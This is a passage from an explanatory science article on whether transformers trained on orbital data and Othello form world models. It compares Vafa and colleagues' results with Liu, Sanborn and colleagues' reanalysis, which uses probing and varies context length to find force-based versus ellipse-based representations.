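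The control did have an advantage, because a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. The network could not work out the mass from the orbit and had to infer its effect from two labelled points. This may explain some of the strange formulas, but not the poor results for our solar system. There the researchers had rescaled the forces on each orbit, so the network needed only the direction of the sun and the relative distance.

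Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello. Over 99% of the moves these networks ranked highest were legal. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to predict the board position, it often misplaced pieces, but the legal moves on the predicted board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had tracked enough of the board to choose a legal move, which was all its training required.

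### Was it the network or the set-up?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the orbit result to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were close together. After training, Liu and colleagues could recover the true coordinates from the network's tokens with an R² of only about 0.86. A network that represents positions this poorly cannot accurately measure the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

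They trained new transformers on simpler orbits with ordinary, continuous coordinates, adding some noise so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could see. Newton's laws need only two, because for a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

and gravity determines the acceleration. The researchers then checked how well simple linear formulas could read different quantities from the network's internal activity:

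| Past positions visible | Forces (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented forces, as Newton would have, when given two positions, and the ellipse, as Kepler would have, when given a hundred. The original failure was therefore not a fixed limit of transformers. But the sun's mass was the same in all the new orbits. In Vafa and colleagues' data it varied, and it can't be worked out from two positions, so limiting the network to two would not have fully fixed the failure there.

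Readings of this kind show only that a network contains information, not that the network uses it. Researchers also have to decide what to look for. Liu and colleagues knew to test for forces and ellipses because physicists had already discovered both.

The ellipse may not be a shortcut. The simulated planets in both studies did not pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse, and Kepler's geometric rule fit the training data as well as Newton's law of gravity did. The network that was given a hundred positions also made more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. For ordinary orbits, Kepler's rule is both general and the better choice. It would fail for a spacecraft that fires its engine and leaves its ellipse, whereas a network that calculated forces could in principle add the engine's thrust to the sun's pull. Liu and colleagues speculate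 that the Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.
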